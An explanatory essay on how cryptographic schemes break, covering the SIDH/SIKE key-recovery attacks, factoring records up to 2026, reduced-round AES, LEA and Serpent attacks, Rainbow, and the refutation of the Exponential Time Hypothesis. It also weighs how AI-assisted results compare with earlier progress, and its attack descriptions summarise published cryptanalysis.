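A thread on NIST's public forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), began on the day the paper appeared. Jao replied within 15 minutes, calling the result legitimate and very impressive. He also mentioned a possible repair from Costello's paper, which was to start from a random curve with no known shortcut. But he warned that the attack's dependence on the special curve might be "spurious".

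On 8 August Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted an attack that did not need the special curve. They had found it mostly independently, although Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project that used similar ideas. If the degree of the extra isogeny is a product of small primes, an attacker can build the isogeny in small steps from any curve. Few numbers of that size qualify, but the attacker can widen the choice by guessing some of the secret steps and ignoring some of the torsion information. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Maino, Martindale and colleagues, suggests 2^108 − 3^60 for $IKEp217, which has no prime factor above 321,193. The attacker would then have to guess the remaining seven steps, which would take up to 2,187 tries. De Feo, a co-inventor of SIDH, showed them how to choose these numbers so that the attack takes subexponential time.

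Their paper also explains how to avoid testing one step at a time. The secret isogeny is one of the entries in Kani's matrix, so an attacker who can calculate the combined map can apply it to a point on Bob's curve paired with zero and learn what the dual of the secret isogeny does to that point. This reveals the kernel of Bob's whole walk, often after a single calculation with surfaces instead of hundreds. The method still needs the extra isogeny, so it works best when the starting curve offers a shortcut to that isogeny.

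Damien Robert removed that requirement on 11 August, twelve days after the original attack. His proof in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (Robert, 2024) uses a trick that works on every curve. Replacing two points *R* and *S* with *uR* + *vS* and −*vR* + *uS* requires only addition, but it acts on pairs of points as an isogeny of degree *u*² + *v*². Some numbers, such as 2^7 − 3^4 = 47, are not a sum of two squares, but every positive whole number is a sum of four (47 = 6² + 3² + 1² + 1²). A similar trick with four points at a time therefore produces any degree the attacker needs.

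Kani's construction then combines four copies of the starting curve and four of Bob's into an eight-dimensional object. Even a compact description of one point on it takes 256 coordinates, so Robert preferred lower dimensions for practical attacks. But his method provably runs in polynomial time, and for SIDH its running time grows no faster than that of the key exchange itself, so longer keys would slow Alice and Bob down about as much as the attacker.

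The SIKE team's website, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, now warns that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and should not be used. At least one product, a messaging app, had already adopted SIDH. Its developers announced on the xx network's forum that they would have to replace SIDH, but that messages remained safe because the app also used a conventional key exchange.

### How surprising was it?

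A year before the attack, Costello had called SIKE's first ten years "a decade unscathed". He compared it with other public-key problems at the same age. Attacks on the McEliece system, for example, had improved by a factor of 2^11 within a decade of its publication in 1978. Costello argued that people should judge a problem by how long its best attack has gone without improvement, and that by this standard SIKE's problem had started better than any other he could think of. He admitted to being partisan, but some outsiders were also impressed. In 2020 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein named SIKE as one of only three remaining submissions to NIST's competition that had lost no security since the competition began, though he found it alarmingly new.

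However, there had been warnings since 2017, when Christophe Petit showed how to use the published torsion points to attack variants of SIDH. Petit combined Bob's secret isogeny, its dual and a map of the attacker's choosing into one isogeny whose degree matched the torsion points, much as Castryck and Decru did later. His attack used single curves instead of surfaces, and it worked only if the degree of Alice's walk was greater than the square of the degree of Bob's. In SIKE the two degrees are about equal. Over the next few years, other researchers extended the attack to more variants, but none of these attacks worked on SIKE's own parameters. By 2022 there was enough of this work for a survey, Kutas (2022), *Torsion point attacks on SIDH-like cryptosystems*.

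Costello took the possibility seriously enough to propose the random starting curve as a precaution. Specialists therefore knew where the weakness might be, but they had no way to exploit it against SIKE, and few seem to have expected the first successful attack to break the scheme completely. The $IKEp217 challenge, which had less than 64 bits of security even against the old attack, went unsolved for 13 months until Castryck and Decru claimed the prize on 22 July.

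The decade without progress was weaker evidence of SIKE's security than it looked. The estimates in Costello's table came from methods that search for a path between two curves and ignore the torsion points. Their stability suggested that finding a path is hard without using those points. But SIKE's attackers could use them, which made the problem easier, and they had been making progress on that easier problem since 2017. As with Dobbertin's work on MD5, that progress didn't change the estimated security in bits until somebody completed the attack. Costello also acknowledged that orders of magnitude more people could explain the main lattice problem than the isogeny problem, so fewer could look for a flaw in the latter.

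### The isogeny problems that survived

The problem behind the old estimates, finding an isogeny between two supersingular curves without extra information, is still hard as far as anyone has published. In the 2024 version of his paper, Robert wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, it still takes exponential time on a quantum computer. His attack and the earlier ones work only if the attacker knows what the secret isogeny does to enough torsion points.

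A scheme's survival depended on whether it published such points. According to Maino and colleagues, the attack also breaks Séta and B-SIDH, two relatives of SIDH, but does not affect the key exchange CSIDH or the signature schemes CSI-FiSh and SQISign. Other researchers proposed versions of SIDH that disguise the published points or hide the degree of the walk, and in 2023 Castryck and Decru listed these among the schemes their attack does not break.

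CSIDH does not need to publish torsion points, because its walks can be combined in either order without them. Robert (2022) points out in *Breaking SIDH* that this same property already exposed CSIDH to a subexponential quantum attack.

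## Why some problems collapse and others wear down

SIKEp434 lost 90 bits of security in a day. SHA-1 lost about six bits to better mathematics in the twelve years after its first break. The usual explanation for such differences is that every trapdoor depends on mathematical structure. An attacker who learns to exploit that structure may be able to do everything the trapdoor's owner can, whereas a symmetric cipher has little of it.

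Each round of AES swaps every byte for another from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and adds part of the key. After two rounds, every byte of the output depends on every byte of the input. An attacker looks for a pattern that survives the rounds, but each extra round makes the pattern fainter and the attack harder. A good new idea therefore tends to extend an attack by one round or reduce the work it takes by a modest factor.

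The argument also suggests that AI may well find much better attacks on public-key problems. Too few people have studied even the oldest of these problems to rule out such attacks, and AI can search for them without tiring. Extra reasoning power seems less likely to break a cipher like AES, and designers could use the same power to make ciphers stronger.

If this is right, trapdoor schemes should break suddenly and symmetric ciphers should weaken in small steps. Factoring, AES and the Rainbow signature scheme are three test cases.

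### Half a century of factoring

RSA has a trapdoor and plenty of structure, which attackers have been exploiting since before RSA existed. The fastest factoring methods all rely on one trick, shown here for 1,817:

1. Square some numbers just above the square root of 1,817, which is about 42.6, and subtract 1,817. The number 43 gives 32, and 47 gives 392.
2. Neither result is a square, but their product is: 32 × 392 = 12,544 = 112².
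3. Multiply 43 by 47 and subtract 1,817, which leaves 204. Now 204² and 112² have the same remainder after division by 1,817, so 1,817 divides their difference, (204 − 112) × (204 + 112) = 92 × 316.
4. Find the largest factor that 92 and 1,817 share. It is 23, and 1,817 = 23 × 79.

The results 32 and 392 were useful because their only prime factors, 2 and 7, are small. For a large number *N*, the attacker collects millions of such results and uses linear algebra to pick a set whose product is a square.

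Michael Morrison and John Brillhart used the continued fraction method to factor a 39-digit number in 1970. The method finds suitable squares from fractions close to √*N*, then tests each result by dividing it by one small prime after another. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, avoids most of the division by using consecutive numbers. If 7 divides the result for 47, it also divides the results for 54, 61 and every seventh number after that, so a program can mark them all without testing each one. The number field sieve, which John Pollard began in 1988, works in two number systems at once, which makes the numbers it has to split into small primes much smaller.

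Marking in advance cuts the attacker's work from about *L*^1.41 steps to about *L*, where *L* is e^√(ln *N* × ln ln *N*). Suppose the attacker accepts results whose prime factors are all at most *L*^*β*. About one result in *L*^(1/(4*β*)) qualifies, and the attacker needs roughly *L*^*β* qualifying results. With marking, each result takes almost no work to test, so the total is *L*^(*β* + 1/(4*β*)), which reaches its minimum of *L* when *β* is ½. Dividing by every small prime in turn instead multiplies the work by another *L*^*β*, and the best total is then *L*^1.41. The number field sieve takes about e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)) steps.

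The table shows the results of these formulas, which leave out constant factors, for three sizes of number. The largest is the size of a 2,048-bit RSA key.

| Method | 129 digits | 270 digits | 617 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every divisor | 2^213 | 2^448 | 2^1024 |
| Continued fractions | 2^84 | 2^129 | 2^207 |
| Quadratic sieve | 2^59 | 2^91 | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | 2^59 | 2^82 | 2^117 |

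At 617 digits, the quadratic sieve saved 61 bits of work and the number field sieve another 29, equivalent to 91 and 44 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. Both would count as moderate discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale, and both save more than Shamir's attack did on a standard knapsack key. They caused no alarm because a 617-digit number was too large to factor both before and after. At 129 digits, where people could run the computation, the two sieves took about the same amount of work. A new factoring method first sets a record at the size where it is only just better than the old one, so a list of records makes progress look smoother than it was.

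### The records from RSA-129 to 2026

In 1977, RSA's inventors challenged the public to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit number. *Scientific American* printed an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored RSA-129 in 1994.

| Number | Digits | Year | Method | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 1994 | Quadratic sieve | 8 months, about 1,600 computers |
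| RSA-155 | 155 | 1999 | Number field sieve | 36 computer-years of sieving |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2009 | Number field sieve | 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2026 | Number field sieve | 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2026 | Number field sieve | 30 GPU-years |

(Some of the names count decimal digits and others count bits. A GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year.)

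Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Lu used AI coding agents to help move an existing program onto graphics chips and tune it, without any new mathematics. According to a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this cut the cost of sieving about tenfold, or 3.3 bits, and the computing bill was roughly $414,000.

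Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored a 270-digit number with Claude and posted its two 135-digit prime factors (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips and that the run took ten days. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) likewise credits Claude with helping to coordinate computing capacity, not with discovering an algorithm.

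Two records were set in one month after six years without any, but the 270-digit number still came later than the long-term trend predicted. Between 1994 and 2020 the record grew by 4.7 digits a year, and at that pace it would have reached 281 digits by September 2026. Progress was slower after 2009, with only 18 digits added in ten years. Compared with that slower trend, the number came about five years early, which is still below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

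Better hardware and programming account for a good part of the progress in factoring. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the old quadratic sieve on modern graphics chips and factored RSA-155 in about 700 GPU-hours, or a month on one chip. In 1999, factoring the same number required the number field sieve and 36 computer-years.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. It rates such a key at 112 bits of security, while *New RSA number factored* gives 107 and the formula without constant factors gives 117. Old 1,024-bit keys are in more danger because factoring one would take only about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November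 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor those keys with less computation and a way to forge their signatures with less computation.

Theoretical advances that autumn did not change these figures. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, gave a computer-checked proof that a method without random choices can factor *N* in fewer steps than any fixed power of *N*. The previous limit for such methods was about *N*^(1/5) steps. Practical methods, which make random choices, were already faster. Google Research posted six AI-generated papers that proved the number field sieve's running time without the usual unproven assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies these papers as a likely source of a rumour that an AI company could break RSA.

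Extra structure in a number can make it easier to factor. In August 2012, when the record for numbers without such structure was 232 digits, a volunteer network factored the 320-digit number 2^1061 − 1, according to *Integer Factoring Records*. A special version of the number field sieve exploits the fact that this number is so close to a power of two. It doesn't help against RSA keys, which are products of random primes and lack this kind of structure.

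### Seven rounds of AES

AES fits the explanation well. Its designers described an attack on six rounds in 1998, and by 2000 other cryptographers had reached seven of the ten rounds in the 128-bit version. Later attacks still stopped at seven rounds, but the work required fell from about 2^120 encryptions in 2000 to 2^99 in 2013 and 2^89 in July 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found its improvement. The best known attack on the full cipher, from 2011, takes about a quarter of the work of exhaustive search.

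The 2013 attack stores a huge table of patterns that can occur in the middle rounds. The attacker guesses parts of the key, works inwards from both ends of the cipher and looks for a match in the table. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Anthropic explains that Mythos found a way to summarise a pattern so that all 256 values give the same answer, which means a single lookup is enough. The new summary takes longer to compute, but other savings made up for most of that.

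Between 2000 and 2013, the work fell by 1.6 bits a year. At that rate, the ten bits saved in 2026 would have taken about six years. Thirteen years had passed since 2013, so the saving was not a discontinuity.

Mythos had a very different result with LEA, a 24-round cipher for small, low-powered devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds took 2^86 work and 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Mythos's attack takes fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and less than an hour on a desktop computer. At a billion steps a second, an hour is about 2^42 steps, so the work fell by a factor of around 2^44. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher. The earlier attack took 2^90 decryptions.

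Attacks on symmetric ciphers can therefore improve suddenly too. LEA's users are safe because the cipher has eleven more rounds, and AES's designers likewise included three more rounds than anyone can attack. Those extra rounds make AES about 40% slower than a seven-round version.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and by 2022 it was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its public key is a list of quadratic polynomials in many unknowns. A signature is a set of values for the unknowns that makes the polynomials produce the document's digest. Solving many quadratic equations at once is hard in general.

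The trapdoor splits the unknowns into two kinds, which cryptographers call vinegar and oil. Oil unknowns are never multiplied together, so once the owner picks values for the vinegar, the remaining equations are linear and easy to solve. In a toy version modulo 11, the secret polynomial is *v*² + 3*vo*. The owner hides it by substituting *v* = *x* + *y* and *o* = *x* + 3*y*, and publishes 4*x*² + 3*xy* + 10*y*². To sign the number 9, the owner picks *v* = 2, which leaves 4 + 6*o* = 9, so *o* is 10. Converting back gives the signature *x* = 9, *y* = 4.

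The secret polynomial is zero whenever *v* is zero. The public one must therefore be zero wherever *x* + *y* is zero, for instance at (10, 1). An attacker who finds points like this is learning the trapdoor. In the smallest version of Rainbow submitted to the competition's second round, there were 64 polynomials in 96 unknowns, and all 64 were zero throughout a hidden 32-dimensional space. Ward Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, found a quick way into that space:

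1. Pick a random point *x*. For any other point *y*, calculate *P*(*x* + *y*) − *P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*), where *P* stands for all 64 polynomials. The squares cancel, so the result is linear in *y*.
2. Rainbow builds its trapdoor in two layers. Because of this, when *y* is in the hidden space, the 64 results have only 32 dimensions of freedom. With 32 unknowns and 32 conditions, about one *x* in 15 has a nonzero *y* in the hidden space that makes every result zero.
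3. Assume this *x* is one of them. Setting the 64 results to zero eliminates 64 of the 96 unknowns in *y*.
4. Solve the original 64 polynomials for the 32 unknowns that remain. Having twice as many equations as unknowns makes this much easier than the original problem.
5. If there is no solution, start again with another *x*. A single point in the hidden space quickly leads to the rest of the key.

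The attack took 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop, which is about 2^49 clock cycles for each processor core in use. This version of Rainbow was meant to be as strong as AES-128 but fell nearly 80 bits short, or somewhat less if the attack used several cores. Part of that loss came earlier, from an attack Beullens published in 2020 that cut the work by an estimated 17 bits. The larger versions also lost security, but breaking them remained impractical.

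Rainbow used two layers for efficiency. A plain oil-and-vinegar scheme with 64 polynomials of the same kind needs about 160 unknowns, and its uncompressed public key takes 412 kilobytes, compared with Rainbow's 149. Step 3 would then leave 96 unknowns for 64 equations, so false solutions would far outnumber the real one. The attack did not break the plain scheme, which is older than Rainbow.

Designers of other schemes make similar trade-offs. ML-KEM, the US lattice standard for exchanging keys, uses lattices with algebraic symmetry, and its smallest public key is 800 bytes. FrodoKEM doesn't use that symmetry, and its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes. Bigger keys could restore HAWK's strength, but Anthropic points out that doubling them would remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

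### Recognising dangerous structure in advance

Factoring fits the explanation worst. It has more than enough structure for a trapdoor, and people have spent fifty years finding ways to exploit that structure, but none of their methods factors in polynomial time on a classical computer. One could reply that factoring will still collapse, since Shor's algorithm would factor quickly on a large quantum computer. But that reply makes the explanation hard to refute, because any structured problem that hasn't collapsed might do so later.

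The size of the drop doesn't separate the two groups well either. Shamir's attack cut the work of breaking a standard knapsack key by about 25 bits, while Wang's cut it by 27 bits for MD5, which has no trapdoor, and the attack on reduced LEA cut it by about 44. Structure is a better guide to whether a repair is practical. A few more rounds would have helped MD5, but no practical increase in key length could have saved SIKE or the knapsack.

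How much attention a problem has received may explain as much as its structure does. RSA and AES are among the most studied targets in cryptography, so most of the easy discoveries about them were probably made long ago. Far fewer people worked on isogenies, Rainbow or LEA. The attention explanation fits factoring better than the structural one does, although the two are hard to tell apart with so few cases.

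Every public-key scheme has structure, so structure alone can't identify the weak ones before they are broken. Experts have also raised false alarms. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk showed that finding a 128-bit AES key amounts to solving 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns, and they proposed a method for solving them. For a while this looked like the kind of algebraic attack that could break a cipher, but the method turned out not to work.

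A narrower test is whether a scheme gives an attacker anything beyond the general problem its designers cite. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme disguised an easy list of weights, SIKE published extra points, and Rainbow disguised an easy set of equations. In all three cases the general problem stayed hard after the scheme fell. An RSA key, by contrast, is little more than the product to be factored. Anyone could have applied this test before the breaks, and some specialists did, since knapsacks and SIKE's extra points both attracted suspicion early. The test would have flagged all three schemes, but it would also have flagged the McEliece system, which disguises an easily decoded error-correcting code and has survived for more than forty years, outliving most of its rivals.

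## Faster in theory, unchanged in practice

The number field sieve takes less work than the quadratic sieve only on numbers longer than about 129 digits. The size above which a new method takes less work than the old one is called the crossover, and for these two sieves it is small enough for real computers to handle. In the autumn of 2026, AI models found algorithms that moved two well-known problems into much easier growth classes, but their crossovers are so large that neither algorithm helps at any size in use.

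### Where a new method overtakes an old one

Suppose a cipher has an *n*-bit key and the best attack is exhaustive search, which takes 2^*n* steps. Somebody then finds a polynomial attack that takes 2^100 × *n*³ steps. The two attacks take the same number of steps when *n* = 100 + 3 log₂ *n*, just below *n* = 121. Another polynomial attack, which takes *n*^100 steps, becomes faster than exhaustive search above about *n* = 996.

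| Key bits | Exhaustive search | 2^100 × *n*³ | *n*^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^64 | 2^118 | 2^600 |
| 128 | 2^128 | 2^121 | 2^700 |
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^124 | 2^800 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^130 | 2^1000 |

The first attack saves 132 bits on a 256-bit key, equivalent to 198 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. It still doesn't let anyone read a message, because it never takes fewer than 2^100 steps. A new method can break something the old one couldn't only if someone can do the work needed at the crossover, the key size where the two methods take equal work. Below that size the old method takes less work, and above it the new method takes even more work than at the crossover.

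An improvement can also be too small to notice. Until 2026, the fastest known way to multiply two *n*-bit numbers took about *n* log *n* steps, and most specialists believed that was the best possible. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, examines a method found by AI that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, for some small positive ε, and finds the result plausible. If ε were 0.01, the method would save about 3% of the steps on billion-bit numbers, before counting any extra constant factor.

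### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem consists of *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its specified position. The task is to find out whether any of the 2^*n* possible settings of the switches satisfies every rule. Like subset-sum, 3-SAT is NP-complete, and engineers can translate many problems in chip design and scheduling into it.

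One easy shortcut uses the fact that each rule excludes one of the eight settings of its three switches, so a program that sets all three at once has at most seven cases to follow. This reduces the total number of cases from 2^*n* to about 1.91^*n*. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.62^*n* steps, or 2^69 for 100 switches. Later researchers reduced the base to about 1.31, but the time remained exponential.

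In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this base can't be reduced below some limit greater than 1, which means that no method can solve every case of 3-SAT in subexponential time. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists used it to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm either.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a separate refutation. OpenAI's algorithm counts the settings that satisfy all the rules, and does so in subexponential time. In a simplified version of the proof that Cook quotes, Shiva Kintali shows that for every positive ε there is a method that takes at most

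*C* × (*n* + *m* + 1)^*c* × 2^(ε*n*)

operations for *n* switches and *m* rules. If ε is 0.01, the exponential part for 10,000 switches is only 2^100. But *C* and *c* depend on ε, and the theorem allows them to be enormous. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, because the new running time is still more than polynomial.

OpenAI checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an effort to understand it. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group wrote a clearer one before OpenAI published the work.

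OpenAI's paper did not give the input size at which its algorithm starts to improve on exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated it from the paper's parameters. The version in the main text tries every setting whenever there are fewer than 2^(10^10) switches. A better version in an appendix does the same on every input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down a problem large enough for the algorithm to help. On 100 switches it would try all 2^100 settings, which is over a billion times as many steps as the 1985 method takes. Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10^10000 switches, or about 2^33219, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

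The thresholds can be this large because the advantage grows so slowly. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) applies a theorem from OpenAI's work to certain lattice problems and gets a running time of the form 2^(*cN*/√log *N*), where *N* measures the size of the problem and *c* is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, this beats 2^*N* only when √log *N* is greater than *c*, which means *N* must be greater than 2^(*c*²). If *c* is 2, the crossover is at 16. If *c* is 10, it is at 2^100. If *c* were 362, it would be close to Szeider's threshold, though Szeider worked from the algorithm's own tests, not from this formula. Smart, who lists ChatGPT as the author "with a lot of prompting", concludes that the thresholds are too large for any practical comparison with existing lattice attacks.

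By the same arithmetic, halving *c* from 10 to 5 would lower the crossover from 2^100 to 2^25, or about 34 million. Szeider's figures describe one algorithm as originally written, so they don't limit what a later version might do.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The lattice standard ML-KEM and its signature counterpart, ML-DSA, rely on a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations in some secret whole numbers, but each equation is off by a small random amount. These errors prevent the attacker from finding the secret with school algebra, so the best known attacks turn the equations into a lattice and look for a short vector in it.

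In these standards the numbers come in blocks, and the lattice has a symmetry: shifting the numbers in every block one place to the right, and moving the last one to the front with its sign changed, always gives another point of the lattice. With blocks of four, for example, (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−2, 3, 1, 0), which has the same length. One short vector therefore immediately gives several more. The length of a block is called the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks is roughly what mathematicians call the rank, *k*. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has a degree of 256 and a rank of 2.

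The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits this symmetry. By CIRG's account, its running time is about

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*),

where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in *n*. With *n* = 256 and logarithms to base 2, *n*^(log *n*) is 256^8, or 2^64, and poly(*k*) multiplies that exponent of 64. If the multiplier were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps. A multiplier of 2 would make it 2^128, and a multiplier of 16 would make it 2^1024. For ML-KEM-512, CIRG's estimate of far more than 2^1000 quantum operations corresponds to a multiplier above 15, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The designers of ML-KEM put the best earlier attack on that version at about 2^151 elementary operations on an ordinary computer.

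The new algorithm gains the most over older attacks when the degree grows. Raising the degree from 256 to 1,024 at a fixed rank increases its exponent by only 56%, while the exponent of the older attacks roughly quadruples. But the stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank instead, which makes the new attack require much more computation. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the algorithm scales with rank. FN-DSA, another signature standard built on these lattices, is more exposed to progress of this kind because its stronger version raises the degree from 512 to 1,024.

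Specialists read the result differently. When the news came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that constants "can be and very often are improved", and that he expected the field to fall back on lattices without the symmetry. In 2022 he had asked why the standards didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. He still saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and systems that use these lattices usually combine them with another method.

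Ryan stresses that the degrees in use, from 256 to 1,024, are much smaller than the attack requires. He advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, although he thinks cryptographers should reassess how strong the keys are. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but says it is unclear whether that will make the standards easier to break. It recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support, which for ML-KEM also means a higher rank.

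Ryan is describing how much computation an attack takes today and Aaronson is guessing how that will change, so they could both be right. Their disagreement is about how far poly(*k*) can fall. For ML-KEM-512, the multiplier would have to drop from more than 15 to between 2 and 3 before the new attack needed as few operations as the old one. Those would also be quantum operations, which take far more resources. Anthropic itself said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

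Attacks on lattices without the symmetry have also become asymptotically faster. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that solves learning with errors, for some ranges of the modulus and the errors, in time 2^(*cn*/ln ln *n*), where *n* is now the number of unknowns. The divisor ln ln *n* grows very slowly. It is 1.83 for 512 unknowns, and doubling it would take about 80 quadrillion unknowns. Hu's analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

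### Discrete logarithms in 2013

In 2013 a new growth class did lead to practical attacks almost at once. The attacks were on the discrete logarithm problem, which many public-key schemes rely on and which asks for the exponent, given a number *g* and one of its powers. The calculation is done in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In fields of small characteristic, the elements are polynomials whose coefficients are remainders modulo a small prime such as 2 or 3.

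A field with 27 elements shows the trick behind the new attacks. Its elements are polynomials in *X* with coefficients 0, 1 and 2, reduced modulo 3, where *X*³ = *X* + 1.

1. Modulo 3, the product *X*(*X* − 1)(*X* − 2) equals *X*³ − *X*. Such an identity holds for every small field. The polynomial *X*^*q* − *X* is the product of *X* − *a* over all *q* elements *a* of the small field.
2. The extra rule turns *X*³ − *X* into 1. The logarithms of *X*, *X* − 1 and *X* − 2 must therefore add up to the logarithm of 1.
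3. Direct calculation confirms this. The rule says that *X*³ = *X* + 1, which is the same as *X* − 2 modulo 3. Cubing again gives *X*⁹ = *X* + 2, which is the same as *X* − 1. The three logarithms to base *X* are 1, 9 and 3, which add up to 13, and *X*^13 is indeed 1.

Older methods tried large numbers of polynomials to find some that split into small factors, much as the factoring sieves do with whole numbers. In February 2013 Antoine Joux showed how to start from an identity that always splits. Replacing *X* with fractions such as (*aX* + *b*)/(*cX* + *d*) produces a large supply of equations. One side of each always splits, and the other has such a low degree that it often does too. Solving the equations in which both sides split gives the logarithms of all the simplest elements. The attacker then rewrites the target in terms of simpler elements, and repeats this until only elements with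 known logarithms remain.

Joux's method still took subexponential time, but it reduced the exponent of the running time from roughly the cube root of *b* to roughly the fourth root, where *b* is the length in bits of the field's elements. That June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a better way to do the rewriting. Each step replaces an element with a polynomial number of others of half the degree. An element of degree *n* needs about log₂ *n* halvings, so the running time is about *n*^(*c* log *n*) for some constant *c*, which is quasi-polynomial. Their analysis relied on some unproven but plausible assumptions.

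The table lists record computations in fields of small characteristic.

| Date | Size of field | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 923 bits | 900,000 |
| February 2013 | 1,778 bits | 220 |
| March 2013 | 4,080 bits | 14,100 |
| April 2013 | 6,120 bits | 750 |
| May 2013 | 6,168 bits | 550 |
| January 2014 | 9,234 bits | 400,000 |
| July 2019 | 30,750 bits | 25 million |

(Joux set the February, March and May records. A group that included Robert Granger and Jens Zumbrägel set the April one, using a similar method that they had found independently.)

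Without constant factors, the formula for the older method gives about 2^147 steps for a 6,168-bit field. The actual computation took about 2^52 clock cycles, so the saving was very roughly 95 bits, or 142 years of hardware progress. This somewhat overstates the advance, because the record setters chose fields whose structure suited the new methods. All the records up to May came before the quasi-polynomial algorithm and relied on the smaller change of growth class, from cube root to fourth root. Most discrete-logarithm cryptography in use at the time was unaffected because it worked modulo a large prime or on ordinary elliptic curves.

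### Which measure should define a discontinuity?

Defining a discontinuity as a change of growth class would reward deep insights and avoid having to choose a key size. But it would rank the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the largest jumps on record, although that result speeds up no computation that anyone will ever run. AI Impacts' definition also requires converting a jump into years of progress at the previous rate, which can't be done with growth classes.

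A better measure of capability is how much computing the best known attack needs at the sizes designers propose. By that measure, Anthropic's lattice algorithm is no improvement, because the older attacks on ML-KEM still need the least computing. Joux's method greatly reduces the amount needed.

A new growth class is better treated as fairly weak evidence about future attacks. In the late 1980s Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found an asymptotically much faster way to multiply matrices. Further work over the following decades lowered the exponent slightly, but programmers never adopted any of these methods because they only beat older ones on impractically large matrices. Joux's method looked more practical from the start because he announced it with a record computation. Neither the lattice algorithm nor the refutation of the hypothesis came with an example, even a small one, of a problem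 solved faster than by older methods.

Cost estimates at practical sizes can also go out of date quickly. Some proposed schemes used special elliptic curves, and anyone who can compute discrete logarithms in a related field of small characteristic can break them. In 2013 Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and two colleagues estimated the cost of attacking several of these curves with the new algorithms. One curve, defined over a field of 2^1223 elements, seemed to keep its full 128 bits of security. Early in 2014 Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Zumbrägel found a more efficient way to represent the field and do the rewriting, and estimated the same curve's security at 59 bits. CIRG's figure for ML-KEM-512 is the same kind of estimate, but the new lattice algorithm's estimated cost would have to fall by about 850 bits just to match the older attacks.

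## Shor's algorithm and the wait for a quantum computer

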